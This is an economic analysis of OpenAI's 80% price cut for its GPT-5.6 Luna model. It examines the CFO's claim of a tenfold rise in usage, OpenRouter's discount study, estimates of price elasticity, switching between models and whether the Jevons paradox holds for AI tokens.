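In every row of the table, Luna's margin is lower after the cut than at launch. It would have stayed the same only if costs had also fallen by 80%, and no published figure is close to that. A lower margin is therefore the best-supported explanation for the rest of the cut. The nano price makes it plausible that Luna started with a large margin. Unreported savings may have made the drop in margin smaller.

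Competition gave OpenAI a reason to accept less profit per token. Woolf pointed out that developers can switch models by changing a setting, and that at its old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. 界面's *OpenAI拟拓展芯片设计等垂直行业，并下调部分模型价格* (2026), a Chinese news report on Friar's remarks of 7 September, said that OpenAI was using price cuts to respond to open-source and open-weight models. Kharazian, of the corporate-card company Ramp, told Fortune (2026) that AI labs were being forced to cut prices and gave Luna as an example. Competitive pressure can explain why OpenAI gave up some of its margin, but we can't tell from it whether any margin was left.

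OpenAI may be selling Luna at a loss to win customers, but there is no direct evidence of it. A company that sells below cost to gain market share normally hopes to raise prices later, but OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna even lower in September and credited improvements to inference and caching, according to Franzen. The newer model may be cheaper to run, so its price doesn't prove that the older one was profitable. Selling Luna at a loss would also have tied up scarce chips that might have earned more by serving Sol, since OpenAI said in its engineering account that demand for its models was growing faster than capacity.

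## What Friar said and what a tenfold rise implies

The tenfold figure comes from a talk Friar gave to investors in September at Goldman Sachs' Communacopia + Technology Conference in San Francisco. Hu (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* that, according to Friar, OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%, "helping drive a roughly 10-fold increase in usage".

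"Helping drive" implies that the price cut was not the only cause. But the words are Hu's paraphrase, and no transcript or recording of the talk seems to be public, so Friar's own claim may have been stronger or more cautious. Hu directly quotes only one remark about Luna, a comparison with the price of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model. At least one retelling omits the qualification. 刘蕊 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press, wrote in *直面 “性价比之战”！OpenAI或调整定价策略* that the cut "has driven" usage up about tenfold.

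Friar almost certainly spoke on Tuesday 8 September, 40 days after the price cut. Hu dates the talk to Monday, which would have been Labor Day, but Goldman Sachs scheduled the conference for Tuesday 8 to Friday 11 September. The photograph Reuters sent out with the story is also time-stamped early Tuesday evening in San Francisco.

### What counts as usage

Hu doesn't say what OpenAI counted. Usage could mean tokens, requests or users. In her post of 31 July, Friar listed user growth, workload growth and API consumption separately among the evidence OpenAI uses to plan its investments. Tokens are the most natural reading because OpenAI bills for them, but agents inflate token counts more than the other measures.

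A hypothetical customer sends Luna 1,000 requests a day before the price cut. Of these, 990 are short customer-service messages like those described earlier, with 1,200 tokens each. The other 10 are steps in an agent's work. At each step, Luna rereads 100,000 tokens, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 500. After the cut, the customer sends the same number of customer-service messages but runs 205 agent steps a day.

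| | Before the cut | After the cut | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests per day | 1,000 | 1,195 | +20% |
| Tokens per day | 2.2 million | 22 million | 10 times |
| Daily bill at list prices | $2.32 | $1.02 | −56% |

This customer now uses ten times as many tokens and sends a fifth more requests, but OpenAI earns less than half as much from it as before. Luna's real mix of work has surely changed less than this customer's, but even a modest shift towards agents would make token counts grow faster than revenue.

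It's also unclear whether the figure covers only the API or includes ChatGPT and Codex. Friar was talking about undercutting the price of open-weight models, which suggests the API. The figure seems less likely to be a count of users, because Luna became the default for free ChatGPT users in August, and a count that included them would probably have risen much more than tenfold.

Hu gives no dates for the comparison either. OpenAI might have compared the last day of July with a day in September, or Luna's first weeks on sale with its best week since. Friar was addressing investors while OpenAI prepared to go public, so she had an incentive to pick a measure and a period that showed a large increase.

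### Revenue and elasticity

Suppose the figure means that API customers bought ten times as many tokens, in the same mix, solely because of the price cut. Ten times the usage at a fifth of the price would double revenue at list prices, and the elasticity would be 1.43, as calculated earlier.

It doesn't matter much that the rise was only roughly tenfold. An eightfold rise would give an elasticity of 1.29 and a twelvefold rise 1.54, and revenue would grow in both cases. The estimate depends far more on the assumption that nothing else raised usage.

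If usage would have doubled without the price cut, the cut accounts for only the remaining fivefold rise. In general, the elasticity should be calculated from the observed multiple divided by the growth that would have happened anyway. In the next table, Luna's revenue before the cut is set at 100.

| Growth without the cut | Rise due to the cut | Elasticity | Revenue with the cut | Revenue without it |
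|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 times | 1.43 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 times | 1.18 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 times | 5 times | 1.00 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 0.75 | 200 | 300 |
| 5 times | 2 times | 0.43 | 200 | 500 |

Revenue doubles in every row, so OpenAI could truthfully tell investors that Luna was earning twice as much as in July. But if usage would have tripled at the old price, revenue is a third lower than it would have been without the cut. The cut produced more revenue than the old price would have only if usage would otherwise have less than doubled.

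Even then, OpenAI's total revenue could have fallen, because some of Luna's new work came from OpenAI's other models. Suppose Luna sold 100 units of usage at $1 each before the cut and 1,000 units at 20 cents each afterwards. Its revenue would have risen from $100 to $200. At launch prices, the same unit cost $2.50 on Terra. If 40 of the 900 additional units had moved over from Terra, OpenAI would have lost $100 of Terra revenue, as much as Luna gained.

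Customers of GPT-5.4 nano also had a reason to switch, since the cut brought the newer Luna to almost exactly the price they were already paying. Each customer who switched added to Luna's usage but left OpenAI's revenue and total token sales about the same. Work that moved from Google's or Anthropic's models did bring OpenAI new revenue.

### Growth without a price cut

Luna had been on general sale for only three weeks when OpenAI cut the price. Companies usually test a new model on a small share of their work before they move the rest, so Luna's usage would probably have kept rising in August at the old price. Even moderate growth would have changed the result. Usage that grows by 13% a week doubles in 40 days, and usage that grows by 21% a week triples.

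OpenAI's overall business was also growing. Friar said enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July, almost entirely before the price cut could have had any effect. If Luna's usage had grown at that pace, it would have risen about 1.4-fold in the 40 days. The cut would then account for a sevenfold rise, which implies an elasticity of 1.2. That probably overstates the cut's effect, since a new model normally grows faster than the company that sells it.

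Codex was gaining users too. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads core products at OpenAI, said in an August interview that it had about 20 million, according to 许's *OpenAI高管预判：Codex与ChatGPT终将“消失*. In September, Friar said it had 25 million. An increase of a quarter can't explain much of a tenfold rise unless Codex users also did far more with Luna. Sottiaux also said OpenAI's models had become about 60% faster over three months, which would have made them more attractive at any price.

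If Friar's comparison starts before 30 July, the price cut explains even less of the rise. For example, if Luna's usage tripled between its first days on sale and the end of July, then grew 3.3-fold after the cut, OpenAI could correctly call this a tenfold rise since launch. But usage after the cut would have grown by less than the fivefold needed to keep revenue at its July level.

The response to the price cut could also have been stronger than the September figure suggests. New models often attract curious users who soon leave, so Luna's usage might have fallen in August without the cut. Forty days is a short time for companies to rewrite software, renegotiate budgets or launch products, so some customers will have responded only after Friar spoke.

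I'd still expect the errors to run mostly in one direction.

### Codex credits and free ChatGPT

After 30 July, OpenAI also charged Codex and ChatGPT Work subscribers fewer credits for using Luna. A subscriber who spent 130 credits a month on the coding task described earlier could complete 10 such tasks at the launch rate and 50 at the new one. To complete 100, the subscriber would have to spend another 130 credits on Luna, either by using allowance that previously went unused or by giving up work on Sol or Terra. Such an increase in usage is a genuine response to the lower price, but it earns OpenAI no extra revenue.

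Users of the free version of ChatGPT, by contrast, paid nothing before or after the cut. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 6 August, announced that Luna would become the default model for free users, with unlimited text chats. Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant that week, and the unlimited chats followed a week later, according to Android Authority. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, got the same changes. Limits remained on file uploads, image generation and other tools.

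Free users also got a button that makes Luna reason for longer before it answers, which raises the number of tokens per question.

OpenAI said at the time that a billion people used ChatGPT every week. If 500 million of them exchanged an average of 2,000 tokens a day with Luna, they would add a trillion tokens a day. Had Luna previously handled 110 billion a day, this would have raised its usage tenfold even if paying customers had sent no additional requests. Both volumes are invented to illustrate why it matters so much whether Friar's figure includes ChatGPT.

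Lower running costs may have led to both the rollout and the price cut. According to 许, Sottiaux said OpenAI had used its own models to cut the cost of running Luna by about 80%. That is far more than the roughly 30% that OpenAI's written accounts support. If the figure is right, OpenAI could have cut the price by 80% and kept the same percentage margin. But the price cut was also 80%, so Sottiaux or 许 may have confused cost with price.

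The total may also include OpenAI's own use of Luna, such as the free Auto-review checks that it moved to the model on 30 July. The company's employees use agents heavily. Friar wrote in July that work through Codex made up 99.8% of the output tokens used across OpenAI each week, but she didn't say how much of that work ran on Luna.

Unpaid usage has to be subtracted from the total before correcting for growth. Suppose Luna's usage rose from 100 units, all bought by API customers, to 1,000, of which free ChatGPT and Auto-review account for 400. Paid usage then rose sixfold, which gives an elasticity of 1.11 and 20% more revenue. If paid usage would have grown 1.5-fold without the price cut, the cut raised it only fourfold. The elasticity is then 0.86, and OpenAI would have had 25% more revenue at the old price.

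### Replit's Free Mode

Replit, which makes AI coding tools, is the best-documented example of a customer using Luna for something new. On 19 August it launched Free Mode, which runs only on Luna. Forlini (2026), in *Replit taps OpenAI’s low-cost Luna model for new ‘Free Mode’*, reported that the feature is free only for subscribers to Replit's Core plan ($20 a month) or Pro plan ($100 a month). They can chat, work out ideas and run simple tasks without using their plan's limited AI budget. When a task is too hard for Luna, Replit's agent switches to another model and returns to Free Mode as soon as it can.

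Catasta, Replit's president, said the 80% price cut made Free Mode possible. This is plausible because, by a rough calculation, an agent step like the one described above, with 100,000 tokens of context, cost Replit about 1.4 cents at Luna's launch prices and costs about 0.3 cents now. The next table gives the monthly cost, at list prices, of a subscriber who stays in Free Mode.

| Agent steps per month | At launch prices | After the cut |
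|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | $2.85 | $0.57 |
| 1,000 | $14.25 | $2.85 |
| 5,000 | $71.25 | $14.25 |

At the old price, a Core subscriber who ran 1,000 steps a month would have cost Replit most of the $20 fee, and one who ran 5,000 would have cost more than three times the fee. Replit would have had to limit usage, which Free Mode was meant to avoid. At the new price, even the heavier user costs Replit less than the fee, although Replit still has other expenses and must pay for the harder tasks it sends to more expensive models.

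This kind of demand rises in jumps. A cut from $1 to 90 cents probably wouldn't have been enough for Free Mode, but somewhere between $1 and 20 cents the feature became affordable, and Replit made it the default for all its Core and Pro users at once. Those users then had no reason to limit their requests, because extra ones cost them nothing. An elasticity calculated from the whole 80% cut averages many such jumps, so it's a poor guide to what another 10% cut would do.

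Replit could have built a free feature without the price cut, though, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash were already much cheaper than Luna in July. The cut made it affordable to offer one with a model that Catasta considered good enough and called "very powerful and reliable." He had a commercial interest in praising Luna, since Replit and OpenAI announced Free Mode jointly and said that more joint launches would follow.

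OpenAI's announcement of 30 July included a quotation from Catasta, so Replit was evidently in contact with OpenAI about Luna before the new price became public, and was not an ordinary customer reacting to it. *Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026), an October newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, lists Replit among the customers that OpenAI won from Anthropic with deep discounts. Some of the work in Free Mode may therefore have run on Claude before, in which case part of Luna's growth came from Anthropic.

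It isn't clear whether Replit's discount applied to Luna. If it did, Replit's price fell by more than 80%, and OpenAI earned less from Free Mode than its list prices imply. For Luna as a whole, if half of the additional tokens had sold at half the list price, a tenfold rise in usage would have increased revenue by 55% instead of doubling it.

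## What OpenRouter measured when the price fell

The best outside check on Friar's figure is *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* (OpenRouter, 2026), a study of token use on the OpenRouter marketplace while Luna and Terra were steeply discounted. OpenRouter published it on 25 August 2026, two weeks before Friar spoke. Unlike Friar's figure, the study's results include dates, a unit and a comparison with an undiscounted model.

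### Two discounts at once

From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers paid half of OpenAI's list price for Luna and Terra. OpenAI cut the list prices on 30 July. From then until 14 August, the two reductions together meant that Luna cost them 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less.

| Dates | Luna, input and output | Terra, input and output |
|---|---:|---:|
| 9–26 July | $1.00 and $6.00 | $2.50 and $15.00 |
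| 27–29 July | $0.50 and $3.00 | $1.25 and $7.50 |
| 30 July–14 August | $0.10 and $0.60 | $1.00 and $6.00 |
| From 15 August | $0.20 and $1.20 | $2.00 and $12.00 |

OpenRouter compared average daily tokens before the discount (8 to 26 July), during it (27 July to 14 August) and after it (15 to 20 August). It used Sol as the comparison because Sol launched on the same day as the other two models and stayed at full price until 17 August. Publicity for GPT-5.6 or growth in OpenRouter's own business should have raised Sol's usage too.

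During the discount, daily tokens rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Sol's rose only 11%, from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion.

Sol then had a half-price promotion on OpenRouter from 17 August, and its usage jumped immediately. Usage of all three models rose sharply when they became cheaper, which is good evidence that price affected usage. The Sol test was short, though. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI also cut Sol's list price, by 20% for input and a third for output, for at least three months.

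### Elasticity and spending

Luna's price fell to a tenth of its launch level and its usage rose 13.8-fold, which is an elasticity of 1.14 by the logarithmic formula. Terra's price fell to two-fifths of its launch level and its usage rose 5.6-fold, for an elasticity of 1.88. OpenRouter published no dollar amounts, but at these prices customers would have spent 38% more on Luna than before and 124% more on Terra.

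Both elasticity estimates assume the deepest discount applied for all 19 days, but Luna was only 50% cheaper for the first three. Allowing for those days raises the estimates slightly, to 1.20 for Luna and 1.94 for Terra, assuming customers respond in the same proportion to cuts of any size.

The estimates also assume that the mix of tokens didn't change. According to OpenRouter's page for Luna, customers of the model's largest provider there paid an average of $0.19 per million input tokens, close to the list price of $0.20. For Terra, customers on OpenRouter paid $0.85 against a list price of $2.00, because 71.5% of the input came from the cache. If the discount attracted agents and cached tokens rose from 30% to 60% of Luna's input, the average price of input would have fallen by about 94%, and the elasticity for input alone would be 0.95 instead of 1.14.

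Terra's higher elasticity is odd, because Terra became more expensive relative to Luna on 30 July. Some customers may have responded to the promotion, which drew attention to both models regardless of the size of the discount. Terra also had little usage to begin with, so a few new customers could multiply it.

With an elasticity of 1.14, OpenAI's 80% list price cut alone would have raised Luna's usage 6.3-fold. Something else would have had to raise it another 60% to reach Friar's tenfold figure. And OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than OpenAI's direct customers, since they chose a service that makes it easy to compare and switch models.

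### A baseline that starts at launch

Luna and Terra went on general sale on 9 July, so the "before" period covers one day when nobody could buy them and their first 18 days on the market. If OpenRouter divided by all 19 days, the baseline is about 5% too low. Customers were also still discovering the models during that period, which is a bigger problem.

If Luna's usage had grown from zero by the same amount every day and kept growing that way at the old price, it would have averaged about three times as much from 27 July to 14 August as it did before. The next table shows how such growth would change the results. The spending columns compare what customers spent during the discount with what they would have spent without it.

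| Growth without the discount | Luna's elasticity | Luna spending | Terra's elasticity | Terra spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.14 | +38% | 1.88 | +124% |
| 11%, as for Sol | 1.09 | +24% | 1.77 | +102% |
| Doubling | 0.84 | −31% | 1.12 | +12% |
| Tripling | 0.66 | −54% | 0.68 | −25% |

Sol was just as new as Luna, and its usage rose by only 11%, which is evidence against the lower rows. But many developers try a flagship on its first day out of curiosity, whereas a company that wants a cheap model for millions of routine requests will usually test it for a few weeks first. Luna could easily have had more growth ahead of it than Sol. Sol may also have lost some work to Luna and Terra during the discount, in which case its underlying growth was faster than 11%.

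Luna's result has little margin for error. If its usage would have grown by 38% without the price cut, the elasticity is exactly 1 and the cut brought in no additional spending. For Terra, usage would have had to grow 2.24-fold without a cut for the same to be true.

### Usage kept rising after the discount

When the half-price offer ended on 14 August, the price of both models on OpenRouter doubled. Their combined volume over the next six days was 38% above its average during the discount. At elasticities of 1.14 and 1.88, Luna's usage would have fallen by 55% and Terra's by 73%.

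Something other than price would have had to roughly triple Luna's usage in less than two weeks to turn a fall of more than half into a rise of 38%. If usage was growing that fast in mid-August, some of that growth had probably begun earlier, and in that case the discount didn't cause all of the 13.8-fold rise.

The choice of baseline may be part of the explanation. OpenRouter compared the six days with the average for the whole discount, and usage may have been much higher by the end of it. If daily volume had reached twice the average by 14 August, 1.38 times the average would be a fall of 31%. Prices were also still below their launch levels, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Some customers may only just have finished moving work to the models because of OpenAI's list price cut.

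OpenRouter gave another explanation on X on 28 August, writing that the higher volume was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. More than 100,000 customers had used Luna or Terra during the discount. About 32% of them used either model in the six days after it ended, and 18% used at least as many tokens per day as before. If no new customers joined, those who stayed averaged 4.3 times as many tokens a day as the average customer had during the discount.

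By around early September, Lemonade, a tool for making Roblox games, had sent Luna 853 billion tokens, according to OpenRouter's page for the model. That is almost 11 days' worth of OpenRouter's total traffic to Sol during the Luna and Terra discount. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, had sent 1.42 trillion. A developer who makes Luna the default in such an application can shift more tokens than thousands of small customers, perhaps for reasons largely unrelated to that week's price.

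OpenRouter summed up the 32% retention as "users stuck around", but that rate is fairly ordinary. Tunguz (2025) reported that most models on OpenRouter keep only 30% to 40% of their users after a month, citing the platform's large study of its traffic, later released as *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026). The two measures aren't quite comparable. Six days is too short to count everyone who uses a model only every week or two, so the true figure for Luna and Terra may be higher. But OpenRouter also excluded "churned" accounts from its data. If those were customers who had left the platform altogether, excluding them makes retention look better than it was.

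The growth continued into September. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) put Luna in first place with 17.4 trillion tokens in the week to 15 September, or about 2.5 trillion a day. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimated that OpenAI processed 1.28 trillion tokens for OpenRouter customers on 26 August, across all its models. The two sources count differently, but Luna's usage evidently grew a lot in those three weeks, while its list price didn't change. Either customers took well over a month to respond to the July price cut, or much of the growth had other causes.

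A longer follow-up wouldn't settle this, because GPT-5.6 Luna began competing with its successor on 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half the input price. The new model handled 2.86 trillion tokens in its first week on OpenRouter, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026).

### Where the tokens came from

Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% before the discount to 7.8% during it, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, which add up to slightly more than 7.1 because of rounding. OpenRouter concluded that roughly three quarters of the gain came from other companies' models.

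OpenRouter found that usage of non-OpenAI models "rose gently" during the discount. A company can lose share without losing business if the total grows, so the three-quarters figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the new Luna and Terra tokens used to go to other companies.

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction. OpenAI's share of all tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, or 1.75-fold, while its token volume nearly doubled. Total volume on the platform must therefore have risen by something like 10%. If OpenRouter had handled 10,000 tokens a day before the discount, the shares imply these changes:

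| Models | Before | During | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna and Terra | 70 | 858 | +788 |
| OpenAI's other models | 640 | 506 | −134 |
| Other companies' models | 9,290 | 9,636 | +346 |
| Total | 10,000 | 11,000 | +1,000 |

Other companies' models processed 3.7% more tokens than before. If their usage would have grown that much without the discount, they lost nothing to OpenAI. Luna and Terra took at most 134 tokens from OpenAI's other models, and the remaining 654 were new usage.

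Suppose instead that everyone's usage would have grown by 10% without the discount. Other companies would then have handled 10,219 tokens, 583 more than they did. Under that assumption, about three quarters of Luna and Terra's gain came from other companies, nearly all the rest came from OpenAI's other models, and the discount created no new use.

OpenRouter's figures are equally consistent with new usage and with usage taken from competitors. On X, OpenRouter attributed most of the increase to "net new tokens + stealing share from competitors", but didn't say how much was new.

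OpenRouter's longer-term growth makes switching look more likely. The platform handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 127 trillion for the week of 7 September. At that average pace, usage grows by about 24% in 19 days, the time between the midpoints of the "before" and discount periods. Usage of other companies' models grew by only around 4%. If it would otherwise have grown by just 10%, less than half the platform's average pace, switching would account for nearly all the usage Luna and Terra gained.

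That isn't proof, because growth on OpenRouter was uneven and other companies' models may have had a slow few weeks for unrelated reasons. But Anthropic, whose customers OpenAI was trying to win, saw its token volume fall while usage generally rose and OpenAI's volume nearly doubled.

Some customers may also have changed where they bought Luna without changing how much they used it. From 30 July, developers paid $0.20 per million input tokens if they bought Luna directly from OpenAI, but $0.10 through OpenRouter. Those who switched to OpenRouter for the lower price would have appeared as new customers in its data, but OpenAI would have sold them the same number of tokens for half the money. OpenRouter's data can't show how common this was.

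### SemiAnalysis's objection

The research firm SemiAnalysis raised a different problem when Sol's half-price promotion began in August. 杨 reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol独家限时半价，SemiAnalysis解读*, for a Chinese financial news site, that the offer applied only on OpenRouter and a similar platform, Vercel AI Gateway. Sol's price did not change at first in OpenAI's own API or on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. SemiAnalysis argued that the two platforms handle a tiny part of OpenAI's traffic but are the main public sources for estimates of AI companies' market shares. If the promotion more than doubled Sol's usage there within a month, investors might think OpenAI had won a major victory over Anthropic.

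SemiAnalysis suggested this might be the purpose of the promotion. That is speculation, and 杨 noted that neither OpenAI nor the platforms had explained their motives. The discount may also have been meant to get developers to try the model. The distortion occurs whatever the motive. During the earlier Luna and Terra discount, OpenAI's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by three quarters and passed 15% on some days. Anyone who used those figures to estimate OpenAI's share of the whole market would have mistaken the effect of a local promotion for a general trend.

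The Sol promotion also covered only customers who bought their tokens through the platforms. Those who connected their own OpenAI accounts still paid full price, so they had a reason to switch to buying from OpenRouter.

SemiAnalysis's point weakens the link between OpenRouter's study and Friar's figure. Most of OpenAI's API customers never got the 90% discount on Luna, and OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't reflect usage on a model provider's own API.

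OpenRouter also has an interest in the result. It earns a small percentage of what customers spend on tokens (Sacra, *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*), so it needs usage to grow quickly when prices fall. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), also from Sacra, estimated that OpenRouter's revenue per token had fallen by about 60% since March. A study that finds discounts attract customers, some of whom stay, also encourages AI companies to offer more discounts on the platform. This is a reason to be wary of the headline, though not to doubt the token counts, especially since a baseline that begins at launch makes the discount look more successful.

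### Jevons paradox or switching

OpenRouter called its results an example of the Jevons paradox, which requires a gain in efficiency. But producing a Luna token took about as much computing on 27 July, when the platform's half-price offer began, as it had the day before. OpenAI's list price cut partly reflected greater efficiency, but the savings it has published come to only about 30%.

Switching between models can reduce total computing. Suppose all 788 additional tokens in the reconstruction moved from larger models that need three times as much computing per token as Luna and Terra. The larger models would have used 2,364 units of computing for work that Luna and Terra would do with 788. Luna's usage would have risen sharply while total computing fell, which is the opposite of a Jevons paradox.

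A looser version of the claim is that lower prices raised total spending. They probably raised customers' spending on Terra, and may have raised it on Luna, depending on how fast Luna would have grown anyway. But money that customers moved from Claude or Gemini to Luna doesn't add to total spending on AI. When one of several similar models becomes much cheaper than the rest, demand for it should be much more elastic than demand for AI as a whole, just as a petrol station that halves its prices will sell far more petrol without making people drive much more.

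On this evidence, most of the increase during the discount probably came from customers switching from other models. The case for new use is stronger after 15 August, when Luna's usage kept growing even though OpenRouter's customers were paying twice as much for it. Agents may have caused some of that growth. OpenRouter reported that requests from agents averaged 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for requests from people. A customer who replaced a chatbot with an agent could therefore use many times more tokens without switching from another company's model.

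## How price-sensitive AI demand is across the market

Demand for AI as a whole should be much less elastic than demand for a single model such as Luna. If every company cut prices by the same proportion, customers would have no new reason to switch models, and total usage would grow only from work that became worth doing at the lower prices.

### Switching and new work

Suppose ten companies sell similar models, and each sells 100 million tokens a day at $1 per million. One of them halves its price and its sales rise to 250 million. Of the extra 150 million tokens, 120 million come from the other nine companies and 30 million are for work that nobody would have paid for at the old price. If all ten companies halve their prices instead, each gains only the 30 million tokens of new work.

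| | Tokens sold by the first company | Total tokens | Total spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 100 million | 1,000 million | $1,000 |
| One company halves its price | 250 million | 1,030 million | $905 |
| All ten halve their prices | 130 million | 1,300 million | $650 |

The company that halves its price alone has an elasticity of 1.32 and earns 25% more. But total usage rises by only 3%, and total spending falls by almost 10%, because customers pay half as much for work they were already doing. When all ten companies halve their prices, the elasticity is 0.38 and spending falls by 35%.

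A standard economic model of competing products puts the relationship into one line:

elasticity for one model = (1 − s)σ + sE

Here s is the model's share of all spending, σ measures how readily customers switch between models, and E is the elasticity for the whole market. If σ is 2 and E is 0.5, a model with 5% of the market has an elasticity of 1.93. Its sales therefore mostly reflect switching and provide almost no information about E. Friar's tenfold figure concerns one model, and OpenRouter's summer discount covered two, so neither can show how total demand would respond if prices fell across the market.

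How easily customers switch models also depends on where they buy. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that the average account on OpenRouter has used more than five models, and that 70% of accounts have used at least two providers. Companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud seem much more likely to stick with one model. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of them used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and that most of the rest used one for more than 90% of their work. Azure offered fewer models, which explains some of the difference, but OpenRouter's data probably still overstate how quickly the average business would switch to save money.

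### The Demirer study

The most careful published estimate of price sensitivity comes from a 12 December 2025 paper by Demirer and colleagues. They used data from OpenRouter and Azure, but estimated elasticities only from open-weight models on OpenRouter.

Price sensitivity is hard to measure, mainly because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Simply comparing cheap models with expensive ones therefore underestimates how much customers care about price. Aubakirova and colleagues made this comparison in their study of OpenRouter's traffic and found that models that were 10% cheaper had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. They interpreted this as relatively inelastic demand, but the comparison can't show what would happen if a particular model became cheaper. Customers may use an expensive model heavily because it's good, and still use more of it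 after a price cut.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same model. Two hosts of the same DeepSeek model sell almost the same product, so quality can't explain much of the difference in their sales. They used 32,539 daily observations to measure how each host's daily tokens varied with its price, speed, response delay and maximum context length.

| What the comparison adjusts for, besides speed, delay and context length | Elasticity |
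|---|---:|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| Each model's demand on each day, and each host's usual popularity for that model | 1.11 |

The last estimate is the study's preferred one. It implies that a host cutting its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could easily be below 1.

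Some of those extra tokens come from other hosts of the same model or from other models. The elasticity for the whole market excludes this switching, so it should be smaller than 1.11. Demirer and colleagues concluded that short-run elasticities were unlikely to justify the Jevons paradox, which would require a market elasticity above 1.

This argument treats 1.11 as a ceiling, but the true ceiling may be higher. Customers should be able to switch easily between hosts that offer the same model, so an elasticity barely above 1 suggests that many of them ignore daily price differences. They might respond much more to a large, permanent price cut. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than customers. According to the study, the long-run effect could also be larger, because companies take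 time to decide whether and how to use AI.

The study also looked at new model launches, which give some evidence on new work. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage almost one for one from its predecessor. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, gained users without visibly taking them from other leading models, and total usage grew too. This is consistent with a low price creating new demand, although something else may have raised total usage in the same weeks.

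An elasticity estimated from daily prices in 2025 may not apply to the 2026 market, in which software chooses and uses most of the tokens. OpenRouter's annual report shows agents' share of tokens rising from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, and open-weight models' share rising from 31% to 78%. The average price customers paid on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens during 2025, because they kept moving to better models as older ones became cheaper, but it fell steeply in 2026.

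### Tokens and spending on OpenRouter in 2026

From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 52-fold and spending rose 8.4-fold, while the average price per token fell by 84%. Those figures give an elasticity of 2.17 under the logarithmic formula. OpenRouter's totals for the year to November, when tokens rose 25-fold and spending ninefold, give 3.15.

OpenRouter published its own elasticity measure in a November post on whether the Jevons paradox was holding. The measure was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The article's explanation is consistent with applying the logarithmic formula to growth in paid tokens and the fall in the average price paid per token. The next table shows what each reading would mean if the average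 price fell by 10%.

| Reading | Change in tokens | Change in spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5.5 (second quarter) | +79% | +61% |
| 1.6 (third quarter) | +18% | +7% |
| 1.2 (fourth quarter to 16 November) | +13% | +2% |
| 1 | +11% | None |
| 0 | None | −10% |

In June, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an economist's view, in line with the Jevons paradox, that falling token prices were causing companies to spend more.

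But the measure can fall even if customers' behaviour doesn't change. Suppose tokens double every quarter because agents are spreading, and customers don't respond to price at all. The measure would be 5.4 in a quarter when the average price fell by 12%, and 1.2 in a quarter when it fell by 44%. The fall from 5.5 to 1.2 may therefore reflect faster price declines in the autumn as much as weaker demand.

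### What flat spending implies

In the four weeks to mid-November, paid tokens on OpenRouter were 39% higher than in the previous four, while spending was about the same. The investor and commentator Paul Kedrosky saw this as a sign that demand was ceasing to respond to price, writing in *Chart of the Day* (2026) that spending was "flatlining" as the elasticity "falls ever closer to zero".

The figures imply an elasticity of 1, not 0. If customers bought 39% more tokens for the same money, the average price must have fallen by 28%. At an elasticity of 0, they would have bought the same number of tokens and spent 28% less. The level that matters for revenue is 1, even though a drop from 5.5 to 1.2 brings the measure closer to 0.

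Kedrosky had a stronger case against the claim that lower token prices raise revenue. At an elasticity of 1, revenue stays the same, so a company that has to serve 39% more tokens is worse off unless its cost per token also falls. A few days earlier, Dubach (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry in *Jevons Paradox in AI*. Google was processing 330 times as many tokens as two years before, but prices had fallen almost as fast, so Dubach argued that cheaper tokens alone would not increase AI revenue.

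Elasticity could still be near zero if usage would have grown by 39% without any fall in price. That is possible on a platform growing as quickly as OpenRouter, but flat spending isn't evidence for it.

A simpler explanation is that customers have fixed budgets, so their spending stays the same when prices fall. OpenRouter suggested that developers and businesses may have started to manage costs more urgently as "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as many tokens as possible, went out of fashion. If so, customers are partly causing the lower average price by choosing cheaper models to stay within their budgets.

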